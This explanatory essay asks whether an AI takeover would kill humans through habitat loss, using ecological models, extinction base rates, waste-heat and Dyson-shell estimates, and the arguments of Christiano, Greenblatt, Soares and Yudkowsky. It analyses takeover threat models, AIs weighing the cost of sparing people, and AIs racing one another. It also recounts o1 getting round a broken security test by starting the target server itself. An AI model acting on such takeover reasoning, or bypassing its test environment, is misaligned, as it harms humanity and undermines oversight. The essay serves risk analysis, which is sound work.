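Eyres and colleagues apply the same kind of curve to individual species. They estimate a species' chance of surviving the next 100 years from the fraction of its original habitat that remains. With their illustrative exponent of 0.25, that chance falls by about 3 percentage points when the habitat shrinks from 100% to 90% of its original area, but by about 11 points when the same amount of land is lost going from 20% to 10%. The exact shape of the curve is unknown, but there is substantial evidence that each further loss does more damage than the one before.

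### Dying out with habitat still standing

A model by the mathematical ecologist Richard Levins helps to explain how a species can die out before its habitat is gone. It treats the landscape as a large number of equal patches, each either occupied or empty. Local populations die out at a rate e, and colonists from occupied patches settle empty ones at a rate c, which has nothing to do with the c in the species–area formula. If people have destroyed a fraction D of all patches, the occupied share p changes over time according to

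dp/dt = cp(1 − D − p) − ep

The first part is colonisation, which depends on how many patches can send out colonists and how many habitable patches are empty, and the second is local extinction. The two balance when p = 1 − D − e/c, so the species persists only if 1 − D is greater than e/c. With no destruction, the occupied share is 1 − e/c, which is the basic result in *Rapid Diversity Loss of Competing Animal Species in Well-Connected Landscapes*. *Interaction between Allee effects caused by organism-environment feedback* uses an equation of the same form for landscapes that are only partly habitable.

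Suppose that e/c is 0.3. In an intact landscape, the species occupies 70% of the patches. After people destroy half of all the patches, it occupies 20% of the original total. Once they destroy 70%, it dies out, although 30% of its habitat remains.

The reason is that some habitable patches are always empty. Their last occupants have died, and no colonists have reached them yet. In this example, these patches make up 30% of the original landscape, however much habitat people destroy. Each loss of habitat therefore reduces the occupied share by the same amount, and the species is extinct when only 30% of the landscape is left.

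The threshold can come much earlier for a species that breeds poorly when it is scarce, for instance because individuals can't find mates. Biologists call this an Allee effect. *Extinction debt repayment via timely habitat restoration* (2018) adds it to a similar model and gives an example in which the population crashes once people have destroyed just over 20% of its habitat. The example's values are illustrative, so 20% is not a general rule.

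Levins's model also assumes that colonists can reach all patches equally well. The Glanville fritillary can't, so for butterflies like it, the layout of the remaining meadows matters as well as their number.

### Extinction debt

In the model, a species that has passed its threshold survives for a while in the remaining patches, but its populations die out faster than colonists can replace them. Ecologists call such species an extinction debt, because the habitat already lost will drive them extinct unless people restore enough of it in time.

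How long species survive after habitat loss depends partly on how many individuals there were to begin with. *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups* (Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues, 2016) combined many studies of extinctions after habitat loss to measure how long half of the expected extinctions took. For mammals, birds, reptiles and plants, this time increased roughly with the square root of the average number of individuals per species before the loss. If one area originally held a hundred times as many individuals per species as another, half of its expected extinctions would take about ten times as long.

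The size of the debt is harder to establish. He and Hubbell argue that it is largely an artefact of the backward method, because ecologists predict too many extinctions, observe fewer, and assume the rest are still to come. *Half-millennium evidence suggests that extinction debts of global vertebrates* does find signs of a real delay, and traces the start of vertebrates' debts to the Second Industrial Revolution, in the late nineteenth century. The paddlefish is better evidence that delays happen, because it doesn't depend on a species–area curve. It stopped reproducing within 12 years of the dam being built, and died out 12 to 17 years after it stopped reproducing.

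In 1994 the ecologist David Tilman and colleagues used a version of Levins's model with many competing species to show that the best competitor can be the first to go extinct. Their result depends on a trade-off in which better competitors are worse colonisers, which *Persistence/extinction scenarios in an almost periodic metapopulation with competition and habitat destruction* (2024) calls a fundamental assumption of the model.

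For example, a slow-spreading tree that can push out any other plant might have an e/c of 0.7. It would occupy 30% of the patches in an intact forest, and it would be doomed once people cleared 30% of the forest. A weed with an e/c of 0.1 could survive until they cleared 90%. Before it dies out, the tree may still be common in the remaining forest, so a visitor could easily think it was safe.

The order of extinction depends on this assumption. In models where animals from good habitat keep topping up populations in poor habitat, weaker competitors can suffer more than strong ones. The trade-off between competing and spreading also doesn't fit people very well, since they dominate most of the places they live in and are exceptionally good at reaching new ones. But Tilman's result still shows that dominance doesn't protect a species from habitat loss.

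### Which species die out, and which do well beside people

A small range is dangerous because a single project can cover all of it. Keil and colleagues found that groups of species with smaller ranges were more vulnerable to loss of area, and most recorded extinctions happened on islands. A specialised diet adds to the risk, since a butterfly whose caterpillars eat only two kinds of plant will die out if both plants do.

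Large animals usually breed slowly, and they need more food and space, so a given area supports fewer of them. The paddlefish had both disadvantages. A fish biologist told Main that most of the world's largest freshwater animals are now threatened.

Other species benefit from the changes people make. Rats eat stored grain and rubbish, breed within months of birth and live almost anywhere. Crows eat scraps and roadkill, and quickly learn where to find more. Cattle are large and breed slowly, but farmers feed them, protect them and clear forests to give them pasture. Their wild ancestor, the aurochs, went extinct in 1627, when the last one died in Poland.

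On most of these traits, people resemble rats more than paddlefish. About eight billion people live across every continent, and they can eat a huge range of plants and animals, although a few cereals provide much of their food. They can also change their way of life far faster than any species can evolve. People can come from thousands of kilometres away to rebuild a town emptied by a disaster, so their e/c in Levins's model must be tiny.

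Humans' large bodies and slow breeding make them more vulnerable to extinction. Biologists often class animals over about 45 kg as megafauna, which includes most adult people. Women usually have one child at a time and rarely start before their mid-teens, so even a fast-growing population takes about twenty years to double. Slow breeding matters most when something keeps killing people, as fishing kept killing paddlefish, because the population could not replace its losses quickly. It matters less if the killing stops and some good land is left.

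One reason to be careful about taking comfort from the rats is that a worldwide range protects a species only if disasters happen in different places at different times. In Levins's model, populations die out independently, so survivors in one patch can resettle another. If something made the air or the climate unbearable everywhere, no unaffected patch would be left to supply colonists. Extinction statistics can't show how much of the Earth an AI would have to alter to do that, because the answer depends on physics and industry.

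Rats thrive in cities because they eat what people eat. Machines don't eat, so land that an AI had rebuilt for its own use might contain no food. People, unlike rats, might be able to tap the AI's electricity and grow vegetables under lamps, but the AI would have to leave them the space and not cut them off. Cattle survive because people want them, and an indifferent AI would have no wish to keep people.

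The curve that Eyres and colleagues use doesn't settle the matter either. They designed their method for species whose populations people have reduced, and it excludes species, such as humans, that are now more abundant than in their evolutionary past.

### Base rates

Another approach is to ask how often species have died out when a far more capable one arrived. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) collects such estimates as a starting point for judging the risk from superhuman AI. They range from 0 to 67%. For the first fifty years after such an AI appears, their weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69% and their weighted geometric mean is 0.52%. Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as rough, and the document's detailed section gives the fifty-year arithmetic mean as 8.24% instead.

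The highest figures come from the large animals of the last Ice Age and the millennia after it, such as mammoths and giant ground sloths. Many of them disappeared after people reached the places where they lived. These are some of the estimates, before any adjustment for time:

| Species at risk | Newcomer | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Large Ice Age animals, counted by genus | People | 67% |
| Large Ice Age animals, counted by species | People | 50% |
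| Large and medium-sized mammals of the same period | People | 34.1% |
| All mammal species, projected over the next 100 years | People | 15.9% |
| Large Ice Age animals, counted by species | An average great ape species | 6.25% |
| Large Ice Age animals, counted by species | An average primate species | 0.11% |
| Island birds | One introduced predatory mammal | 0.58% |
| Island birds | One introduced plant-eating mammal | 0% |

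Part of the spread comes from which species are counted. Moving from large Ice Age species to all living mammals cuts the figure from 50% to 15.9%, even though the second number includes extinctions that have not happened yet. Freitas-Groff doesn't give a figure for all known species, but the 912 recent extinctions that Saban and Wiens studied, in a dataset of almost two million species, come to about 0.05%, a thousandth of the figure for large Ice Age species. Because the record has gaps, 0.05% is certainly too low as an estimate of the share of species people have wiped out.

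The choice of newcomer matters just as much. There are eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, only people have caused other species to go extinct. Dividing 50% by eight gives 6.25%, and dividing it by 450 primate species gives 0.11%. Dividing is reasonable if the question is what usually happens when a fairly clever animal evolves. Those who worry about superintelligence would reply that the right comparison is people, the only animals that have built industries and spread across the whole planet, so the 50% should not be divided.

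The two means differ because tiny estimates lower the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean, which a few high estimates can pull up on their own. For estimates of 50% and 0.05%, the arithmetic mean is about 25% and the geometric mean is about 2%. Neither is the correct summary, but someone who thinks the Ice Age animals might be the right comparison should give more weight to the arithmetic mean, since a modest chance of a 50% risk is still a serious risk.

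The fifty-year figures also depend on how quickly an AI would cause extinctions. If it caused them no faster than early people did, fifty years would be too short for the human-based estimates to count. If its speed depended on how much computation it could do, those estimates would count in full. Freitas-Groff gives weight to both possibilities. In the summary table, the arithmetic mean over the AI's whole lifetime is 8.91% and the geometric mean is 1.19%.

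Base rates like these help counter the idea that human extinction from AI is too strange to take seriously. They also suggest that extinction is not the normal result when a more capable species arrives, since most species have so far survived the arrival of people. Freitas-Groff notes that the more someone bases their estimate on people's effect on animals, the more they should worry about AI. By comparison, the estimates for other suggested threats to humanity, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, have a fifty-year mean of only about 0.005%.

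But an average across species is a poor guide to what would happen to one particular species. People are large and slow to breed, like the mammoths, but also numerous and widespread, like the rats, so it isn't clear which row of the table they belong in. The mammoths were once widespread too, living from western Europe to North America, and they still died out. All the high figures also come from one event, the spread of humans across the world. Half of the large Ice Age species died out, but one case of a far more capable species spreading isn't enough to estimate how often such an event ends badly. Freitas-Groff adds that the figures could be too low, because an AI might be much further ahead of people than people are of other animals, or too high, because people may get to design it.

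The biggest problem for the habitat argument is that many of the losses may have had other causes. Hunters killed many of the large Ice Age animals, and researchers still disagree about how much the changing climate contributed. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that hunting and disease may have no equivalent in AI, but treats them all as cases of a species using an ecosystem without regard to its neighbours, which groups killing animals for meat with taking their land. The island birds are the only group in the table for which the effects of killing and habitat loss can be partly separated. An introduced predator made a bird species slightly more likely to die out, while an introduced plant-eater, which could harm birds mainly by changing the vegetation, had no measured effect.

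## How AI resource use could make Earth unlivable for people

Farmers grow crops on about 16 million square kilometres of land. If machines took over all but one ten-thousandth of it, the remainder would be about the size of Greater London and could feed some 800,000 people at present yields. Nearly everyone else would starve, but humanity would not go extinct if the survivors could hold on to their fields and keep them fertile.

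Habitat loss would therefore have to be almost total to kill everyone, or else change something that affects people everywhere, such as the temperature or the air. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that if people rush into building smarter-than-human AI, it will most likely wipe out humanity as it "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end". An AI doing that could kill people in several ways, some of them long before it had used up the planet.

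### How far today's AI is from planetary scale

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7% of world consumption, which the agency puts at 28,600 TWh in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026). The share was about 1.5% in 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those built for AI used 50% more. In its latest outlook, from November 2026, the agency projects that data centres will use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That would be about 3% of the world's electricity.

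Electricity is only part of the energy people use. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put total consumption in 2022 at 180,000 TWh, including fuel for cars, boilers and furnaces. That is an average of about 20 terawatts (TW). Data centres average 0.055 TW, less than 0.3% of the total.

The growth of large AI sites already strains power grids. Fewer than 100 of them would need 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain uses at peak demand, according to *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. But the IEA also describes shortages of memory chips and gas turbines, queues for grid connections, and local opposition. It estimates that world energy demand in 2035 will be 1–4% higher if AI speeds up economic growth.

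The first premise requires much faster growth, through an industrial expansion in which AI-run mines, factories and power plants build more mines, factories and power plants. At present AI relies on people for nearly all of that work. If machines could do it, the pace would depend mainly on how long one set of factories took to build a second. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, while one growing at 30% doubles about every two years and eight months. No large economy has sustained growth close to 30%, and China's grew by about 14% in 2007, its best year this century. Still, a solar panel generates as much energy as it took to make within a year or two, so a shortage of energy alone would not rule out such growth.

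### Covering the land

Each square metre of ground receives roughly 200 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night, and a solar panel that converts a fifth of it yields 40 watts. Half a million square kilometres of panels, an area the size of Spain, would supply the 20 TW that people use now. Panels covering the Sahara could supply about 18 times as much. If energy use rose a hundredfold, panels would have to cover 50 million square kilometres, which is a third of all land and slightly more than the world's cropland and pasture combined.

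Deserts are an obvious site for solar farms, but farmland also suits them because it is flat, already cleared and often close to power lines. Suppose a hectare of solar farm sells 700 megawatt-hours a year at $30 each, which brings in $21,000. A hectare of wheat that yields four tonnes at $250 a tonne brings in $1,000. These are round numbers that leave out the cost of the panels, but the gap is large. Wheat is still grown because demand for electricity is limited and because hungry people would bid up the price of grain if fields became scarce. An economy of machines might have a use for almost any amount of power, and people who had lost their jobs to those machines might have no money to buy grain, in which case famine would begin long before all the farmland was gone.

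Even if machines covered much of the Earth's land with solar panels, some people could probably survive by growing potatoes on land too steep, cloudy or remote to be worth covering. These refuges would disappear only if the machines covered practically all the land on Earth or something else ruined the land they left. At 40 watts per square metre, covering all of it would supply about 6,000 TW, or 300 times what people use today.

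### Waste heat

Nuclear reactors take up far less land than solar panels, but they turn energy that would otherwise have stayed in atoms into heat. Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat, whatever they use it for.

Earth absorbs about 121,000 TW of sunlight, or 238 watts for each square metre of its surface. It keeps a steady temperature by radiating the same amount into space. If machines add heat, Earth has to radiate more, and for that it has to be warmer. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so Balbi and Lingam's model comes down to

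ΔT = T₀ × ((1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1)

where ΔT is the warming, Q is the added heat in watts per square metre, and T₀ is the present average surface temperature, 288 kelvins or about 15°C.

Q is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, far less than the 2.7 that people have added through greenhouse gases. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps nearly 4 watts per square metre. Machines would have to release about 2,000 TW to match that with heat alone, a hundred times as much as people release today. The table gives the time it would take to reach that level and three higher ones, starting from 20 TW.

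| Effect | Heat released | Multiple of today's energy use | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same heating as doubled carbon dioxide | 2,000 TW | 100 | 156 | 18 |
| 6°C of warming | 10,000 TW | 500 | 210 | 24 |
| 12°C of warming | 22,000 TW | 1,100 | 237 | 27 |
| 42°C of warming | 88,000 TW | 4,400 | 284 | 32 |

Balbi and Lingam take the three temperature increases from earlier research. A rapid rise of 6°C might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide. A rise of 12°C could cause enough heat stress to make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people and most other mammals, though presumably not Antarctica or the highest plateaus. With a rise of 42°C, the planet could start losing its water to space, and people would die of the heat well before the water was gone.

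The formula leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, so it gives only about 1.2°C for the first row, whereas climate scientists' best estimate for doubled carbon dioxide is about 3°C. If waste heat had the same effect, 4,000 TW would be enough for 6°C. The table shows when machines would reach each level of power, but the oceans would take years or decades longer to warm. Including the feedbacks matters little when growth is fast, because at 30% a year it takes only three and a half years to get from 4,000 TW to 10,000. More efficient machines would not delay the warming much either. If they gave off a tenth as much heat, growth of 30% a year would cancel the gain in nine years.

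Solar panels add less heat, because Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight they capture anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would heat the planet only 30% as much as other sources of the same power. Real panels turn most of the light they absorb straight into heat. On pale desert sand, which reflects a lot of sunlight, they might add about as much heat as the electricity they supply, but over dark forest or sea they would add very little. If an AI relied on panels instead of reactors, the main problem for people would therefore be lost land rather than added heat.

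All these dates assume that growth continues on Earth. Balbi and Lingam, writing about technological species in general, find that even 1% growth a year would make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within about a thousand years. They also describe ways to avoid this, such as slowing down, moving industry into space or shading the planet. Shading could be as bad for people as the heat. An AI would have to block about 8% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs to cancel 10,000 TW of heat, and more than 70% to cancel 88,000 TW. Few crops would grow in the light that remained after 70% was blocked.

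An AI would also have reasons to avoid overheating the Earth, since power plants and computers work less well in hot surroundings. But a processor can run at 80°C, while a person can't survive more than a few hours in saturated air at 35°C. If the AI stopped only when the heat began to harm its machines, it might be too late for people.

### Carbon dioxide and poisons

An expansion powered by coal and gas would do its damage sooner. People release about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year from fossil fuels, and doubling the amount now in the air would take about 900 billion tonnes if oceans and plants absorbed none of it. If emissions grew by 30% a year, the doubling would take 12 years, or about 15 if oceans and plants absorbed half. Known fossil fuel reserves contain enough carbon for this. The damage would also outlast the machines, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries,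 while machines stop producing waste heat once they are turned off.

So far data centres contribute little to global warming. The IEA expects their emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes a year by 2035, about 2% of what the world's power stations emit. A doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would be a catastrophe for many countries, but it would be very unlikely to cause human extinction by itself.

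The danger from poisons is harder to quantify. Factories limit the toxic gases and metals they release partly because their workers and neighbours would otherwise breathe and drink them. A factory with no people in it would need filters only if a law required them and somebody enforced it. Most pollution stays fairly local, however, so poisoning the whole planet would take either a long-lasting poison that spread everywhere or dirty industry almost everywhere. Running out of oxygen is much less likely, because burning every living thing on Earth would use up only about 0.1% of the oxygen in the air.

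### Burning the biosphere and blocking the Sun

One suggested way AI could make Earth unlivable is by burning every living thing for energy. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, mostly in trees. Burning them all would release about as much energy as people now use in 30 years, or about as much as Earth absorbs from the Sun in two days.

Those who expect the worst argue that an indifferent AI could put up solar panels and still harvest the forests for energy, even if panels are the better source. On this view, it would take any resource that yields more energy than collecting it uses. Most forests would qualify, because felling and hauling timber uses only a small part of the energy in the wood. Plankton might not, because it is scattered through seawater.

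The reply is right about an AI with machines to spare. Early in an expansion, though, machines are scarce, and a machine cutting down trees can't be making solar panels that would produce power for 30 years. An AI trying to expand quickly would leave most forests until later, except those standing where it wanted to build. Once it had machines to spare, the energy in the forests would be trivial compared with what it already had, but a strictly indifferent AI would take it anyway. People would then have no crops and only a few months' worth of stored grain.

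The Sun offers far more energy, and only about 4.5 ten-billionths of its light reaches Earth, according to Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. An AI that wanted all of that energy could surround the Sun with collectors, known as a Dyson shell, and Earth would lose its daylight unless the AI left a gap. Yudkowsky expects that it would not leave one, even though it would lose very little energy by doing so.

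Whether Earth would also freeze depends on what the AI did with the energy. If the shell lay inside Earth's orbit and the AI used the power for computing, the shell would give off nearly all of that energy as infrared. Earth could stay warm, but it would be dark, and plants can't grow on infrared. If the AI stored the energy, beamed it elsewhere or took the Sun apart for its hydrogen, Earth would be both dark and frozen. Either way, only people with their own reactors and lamps could keep growing food, and only while the AI left them alone.

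A shell around the Sun is therefore one of the few routes that could reach almost every refuge, but it would come very late. The Sun's output is about 19 trillion times the power people use. If an industry started at people's current power use and grew by 30% a year, it would pass a hundred times that level after 18 years and match the Sun's output after about 117. At any steady growth rate, reaching the hundredfold level would take less than a sixth of the time needed to match the Sun. So the by-products of rapid industry are a much more serious and plausible danger than the shell. The order could be different if an AI moved into space early, but it would have to build its first rockets and factories on Earth. An AI might also kill people sooner to stop them building a second superintelligence, but that would be rivalry rather than a side effect.

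### One planner or many firms

A single AI in charge of all industry would suffer all the damage from overheating its machines, and could stop warming the planet at whatever temperature suited it. But if ten thousand firms each own one power plant, each firm gets all the electricity from its plant and suffers only a ten-thousandth of the harm the plant causes. Every firm might therefore build another plant, even if it would prefer a cooler planet and cares a little about people.

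This is closer to how people have destroyed habitats. Farmers cleared most of Europe's forests over thousands of years without an overall plan, each taking the fields they needed, and the aurochs had fewer and fewer places to live. Scattered ownership can also protect people in a way that a single indifferent planner would not, since one owner who cared about them could keep a valley as farmland whatever the neighbours did. But that owner could not stop the neighbours' activity from heating the valley.

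Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe how an economy of this kind might kill people. They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and sort possible cases by who intended it: states, other institutions, individuals, AI itself or nobody. They illustrate the last case, unintentional omnicide, with a story they present as a possibility to avoid.

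In the story, language models take over much business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. People make friends with the robots. Many of the robots argue for their own rights, and more and more countries grant those rights. From 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon outdo people at almost every job and become the main buyers of goods as well as the main producers. AI systems advise politicians and later win office. Eventually people have little money and only a minority of the votes.

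Then, in one region after another, farming becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Pollution that doesn't harm machines builds up in some places. People protest, but they are outnumbered. Within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture, most of the remaining people have died of hunger or other side effects.

This scenario assumes very fast growth. Solar panels on all the world's cropland would produce about 640 TW, 32 times as much energy as people use now. For machines to need that much within five years, their economy would have to start at the size of today's world economy and double every year. Famine could begin before panels covered all the cropland, because people without money go hungry as soon as food prices rise. But the last few hundred thousand people would be much less likely to starve as a side effect, because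 they would be living on land that nobody else wanted.

Some of the deaths in the story are deliberate. When some people turn to violence to regain control, the machines have them "quickly killed off as pests". Nobody in the story set out to exterminate humanity, but this is still hostility, and it began with land use, as hostility to the thylacine did.

Critch calls the wider process "industrial dehumanization", in which companies gradually automate enough industries to keep an economy going without any people in it. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch writes that people might let this happen because perhaps 1–10% of them would be willing to tolerate it, and that minority would become more and more powerful. Critch puts the chance of extinction by this route at about 50%, on top of a 35% chance that humanity dies because it loses control of one of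 the first AGI systems. These personal estimates leave humanity a 15% chance of surviving to 2050.

One objection is that any technology able to run a whole economy without people would also make much quicker disasters possible, so a slow one might not have time to finish. Another is that people who still controlled their AI systems would have little reason to let the farms close. Critch replies to the second objection that control could pass to the minority who don't mind. In the post, he proposes strengthening industries that look after people, especially healthcare, so that powerful companies have a commercial interest in keeping people alive. Farmers and food companies already have this interest, but only while their customers can pay.

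## What it would cost an AI to spare people

A farmer who leaves a pond for the newts loses whatever that ground would have grown. An AI that kept people alive through an industrial expansion would mainly lose time, because it would have to build more slowly, build somewhere else, or stop to move people out of the way. The third premise of the habitat argument is that the AI would give people too little weight to spare them. Whether that is true would depend on how much the AI valued the lost time.

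In a post called *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argued that an AI with no concern for people would take everything they depend on. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should estimate how much more an AI could get by killing people. Christiano's own guess was between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.

Most of that loss would come from delay. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI's expansion by "more like a month than a year". He treated the energy in forests as negligible, along with the resources a very powerful AI would need to guard against human resistance. An AI would gain so little from letting people die that even a tiny preference for or against their survival would matter more than the resources. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people nearer to 50% than to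 99%.

### When a small weight is enough

Christiano's reasoning comes down to an inequality. The AI spares people if

w > c

where c is the cost of sparing, meaning the share of its eventual resources that the AI would give up by keeping people alive, and w is the largest share it would be willing to give up for that purpose. An indifferent AI has a w of zero. A hostile AI has a negative w and would pay to have people gone. Christiano's claim is that c is so small that almost any positive w exceeds it.

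Astronomy offers a way to check. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so a spacecraft leaving today could never reach a galaxy more than about 16.6 billion light-years away, even at the speed of light, according to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022). Each year of waiting brings that limit about one light-year closer. An AI that wanted everything within reach would lose a thin outer shell of the sphere around it. Because volume grows with the cube of the radius, the share it loses is three times the share of the radius:

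c ≈ 3t / 16,600,000,000

where t is the delay in years. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, which gives an idea of what each delay would cost in stars.

| Delay | Share of resources lost | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 in a trillion | 2 billion |
| 1 month | 1 in 66 billion | 30 billion |
| 1 year | 1 in 5.5 billion | 360 billion |
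| 5.5 years | 1 in a billion | 2 trillion |

Christiano's range therefore corresponds to delays of two days to five and a half years. Slower spacecraft would hardly change the shares, because they would cover less distance in every year, including the year lost to delay.

The length of the delay is harder to estimate because it depends on how fast the AI's industry grows. Suppose that sparing the Earth meant the AI started moving into space with only a tenth of the industry it could otherwise have used. Its industry would then have to grow tenfold to catch up, which would take a little over three months if it doubled every month. At 30% growth a year, catching up would take almost nine years, and c would be about 1.6 billionths, slightly above Christiano's range. The AI would lose least by waiting in the fastest expansions, which are also the ones that would kill people soonest.

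### Sparing people without sparing the Earth

An AI could boil the oceans and still keep people alive, as Ryan Greenblatt describes in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) and the discussion below it. The AI would expand at full speed until it had enough machines to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume expanding. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Leaving the Earth intact and building more in space would cause a longer delay, though probably still under a year.

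Suppose an AI would give up at most one ten-billionth of its resources to keep people alive. Protecting the Earth would take a year and require giving up about 1.8 ten-billionths, while sheltering people would take a month and require about 0.15 ten-billionths. The AI would therefore shelter people but destroy the Earth as a habitat. Zoos similarly kept some *Partula* snails alive in captivity after the wolfsnail had taken over their islands.

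An AI would give up much less by sustaining people than by accepting the delay. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, as Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. That is about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output. Crops store only around 1% of the light they receive, so feeding everyone would take perhaps a hundred times as much, which is still a trivial share of the Sun's output.

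### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt used these considerations to estimate probabilities. The estimates are personal judgements from notes Greenblatt describes as low-effort and very speculative, and they all assume that misaligned AIs have already taken over.

He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. They might care slightly about people themselves, or expect someone else, such as aliens they met later, to reward them for sparing people. He puts the chance that a small motivation would not be enough at about 20%, but lowers this to 15% because the motivation might be large. Multiplying the 85% chance that the AIs have a motivation by the 85% chance that it is enough gives about a 72% chance that people are spared. After a small allowance for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion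 kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

| Cause of death | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically changed | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | no figure | 5% |

The extinction column adds up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the overall expected death toll is about half of humanity. This figure averages over very different futures, some with few deaths and some with no survivors, so four billion isn't necessarily the most likely death toll. Greenblatt also counts some fates other than dying as death, such as an AI rewiring someone's brain without their consent until they are effectively a different person.

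The result depends heavily on the 85% chance that AIs would care at least a little about people, for their own reasons or in the hope of trade. One commenter could not go above 10–15%. With 12% in place of 85%, Greenblatt's multiplication gives about a 90% chance that people are not spared. Greenblatt also became somewhat less optimistic. In a later comment below the post, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of something close to extinction at about 25%. He thought it only 35% likely that AIs would themselves care enough to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources on people. Most of his optimism therefore depends on other beings rewarding AIs for keeping humans alive, and there is even less evidence about those beings than about AI.

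### How a small motivation can fail

The value of c is tiny only if the AI is patient. If the AI instead valued anything it gets next year 10% less than the same thing this year, it would lose almost 1% of the value of everything it will ever have by waiting a month. That is hundreds of millions of times the figure in the table, so such an AI would need a much stronger motivation to wait. Greenblatt adds that impatience would make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI would gain less from distant galaxies and have more reason to accept a deal with people now.

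An AI would also give up more by sparing people if it were racing another AI. Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size that double every month, and resources eventually go to each in proportion to its industry. If one pauses for a month to build shelters, its industry ends up half the size of the other's. It then gets a third of the resources instead of half, so it loses a third of what it would have had. Even if both AIs preferred that people survive, they might not pause unless they could agree to do so together.

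Greenblatt also worries that an AI might neglect to keep people alive because the task was such a low priority, even though it would have been willing to spend the resources. People and their organisations are bad at this kind of task. A company might sincerely want to save the orchids beside its car park but mow them anyway because protecting them is nobody's job. Greenblatt thinks that neglect is plausible but unlikely, since an AI managing a huge industrial expansion might be better than people at handling small tasks.

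### If the weight is zero

Soares replied that Christiano was answering a different question. Soares had set out to show only that "if the AI is utterly indifferent to us, then it kills us", and he added a line at the top of the post to say so. If w is zero, giving up even one part in a trillion to spare us is too much. Soares also believes that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving AI the right goals.

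Yudkowsky makes the same point about sunlight, in reply to enthusiasts for faster AI development, who often say that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He compares asking it to leave a gap in a Dyson shell so that sunlight reaches Earth with asking Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury goods company LVMH, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault would not miss the money, but that gives him no reason to send it. His fortune would cover about 2.2 billion such gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that.

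Yudkowsky stresses that this argument is narrow. It refutes the claim that people are safe because space is large, and it assumes that the AI has no interest in them. The gap is also a poor guide to c for an AI that goes on to other stars. Such an AI would lose less than a billionth of the output of one star among 2 × 10²¹, so the lost sunlight would matter far less than the delay.

*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives more everyday examples. Keeping a pile of forty-one stones in your house would take almost no effort, but you probably don't do it. Most people could easily spare enough sugar to keep the nearest anthill well fed, but hardly anyone does. According to the supplement, leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would also take some engineering. Solar collectors inside Earth's orbit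 would circle the Sun faster than Earth does, so the gap would have to keep moving through them to stay in line with Earth. Their waste heat could also cook the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

An AI content with a few gigawatts would never surround the Sun. Yudkowsky replies that companies would regard an easygoing AI as a failed product and build a more ambitious one. He cites OpenAI's o1 as an example of ambition. In 2024 the company tested o1 on a computer security challenge, but the server it was meant to break into had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a mistake in the test's setup, started the server itself and got the answer from it. This is good evidence that training makes models persistent at a task they are given, but weak evidence that an AI would want all of a star's energy.

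An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive for what they produce. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines an AI that doesn't value people's welfare and can take whatever they make. If it takes everything, people have no reason to produce more than they need to survive, so a patient AI does better by taking part of each year's output, as a dictator who expects to rule for decades might tax farmers instead of looting them. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't flee to a rival AI, and that the AI cares too little about the future. In the inequality, people's output reduces c. If that output is worth more to the AI than what it gives up by sparing them, c is negative and even an indifferent AI spares them.

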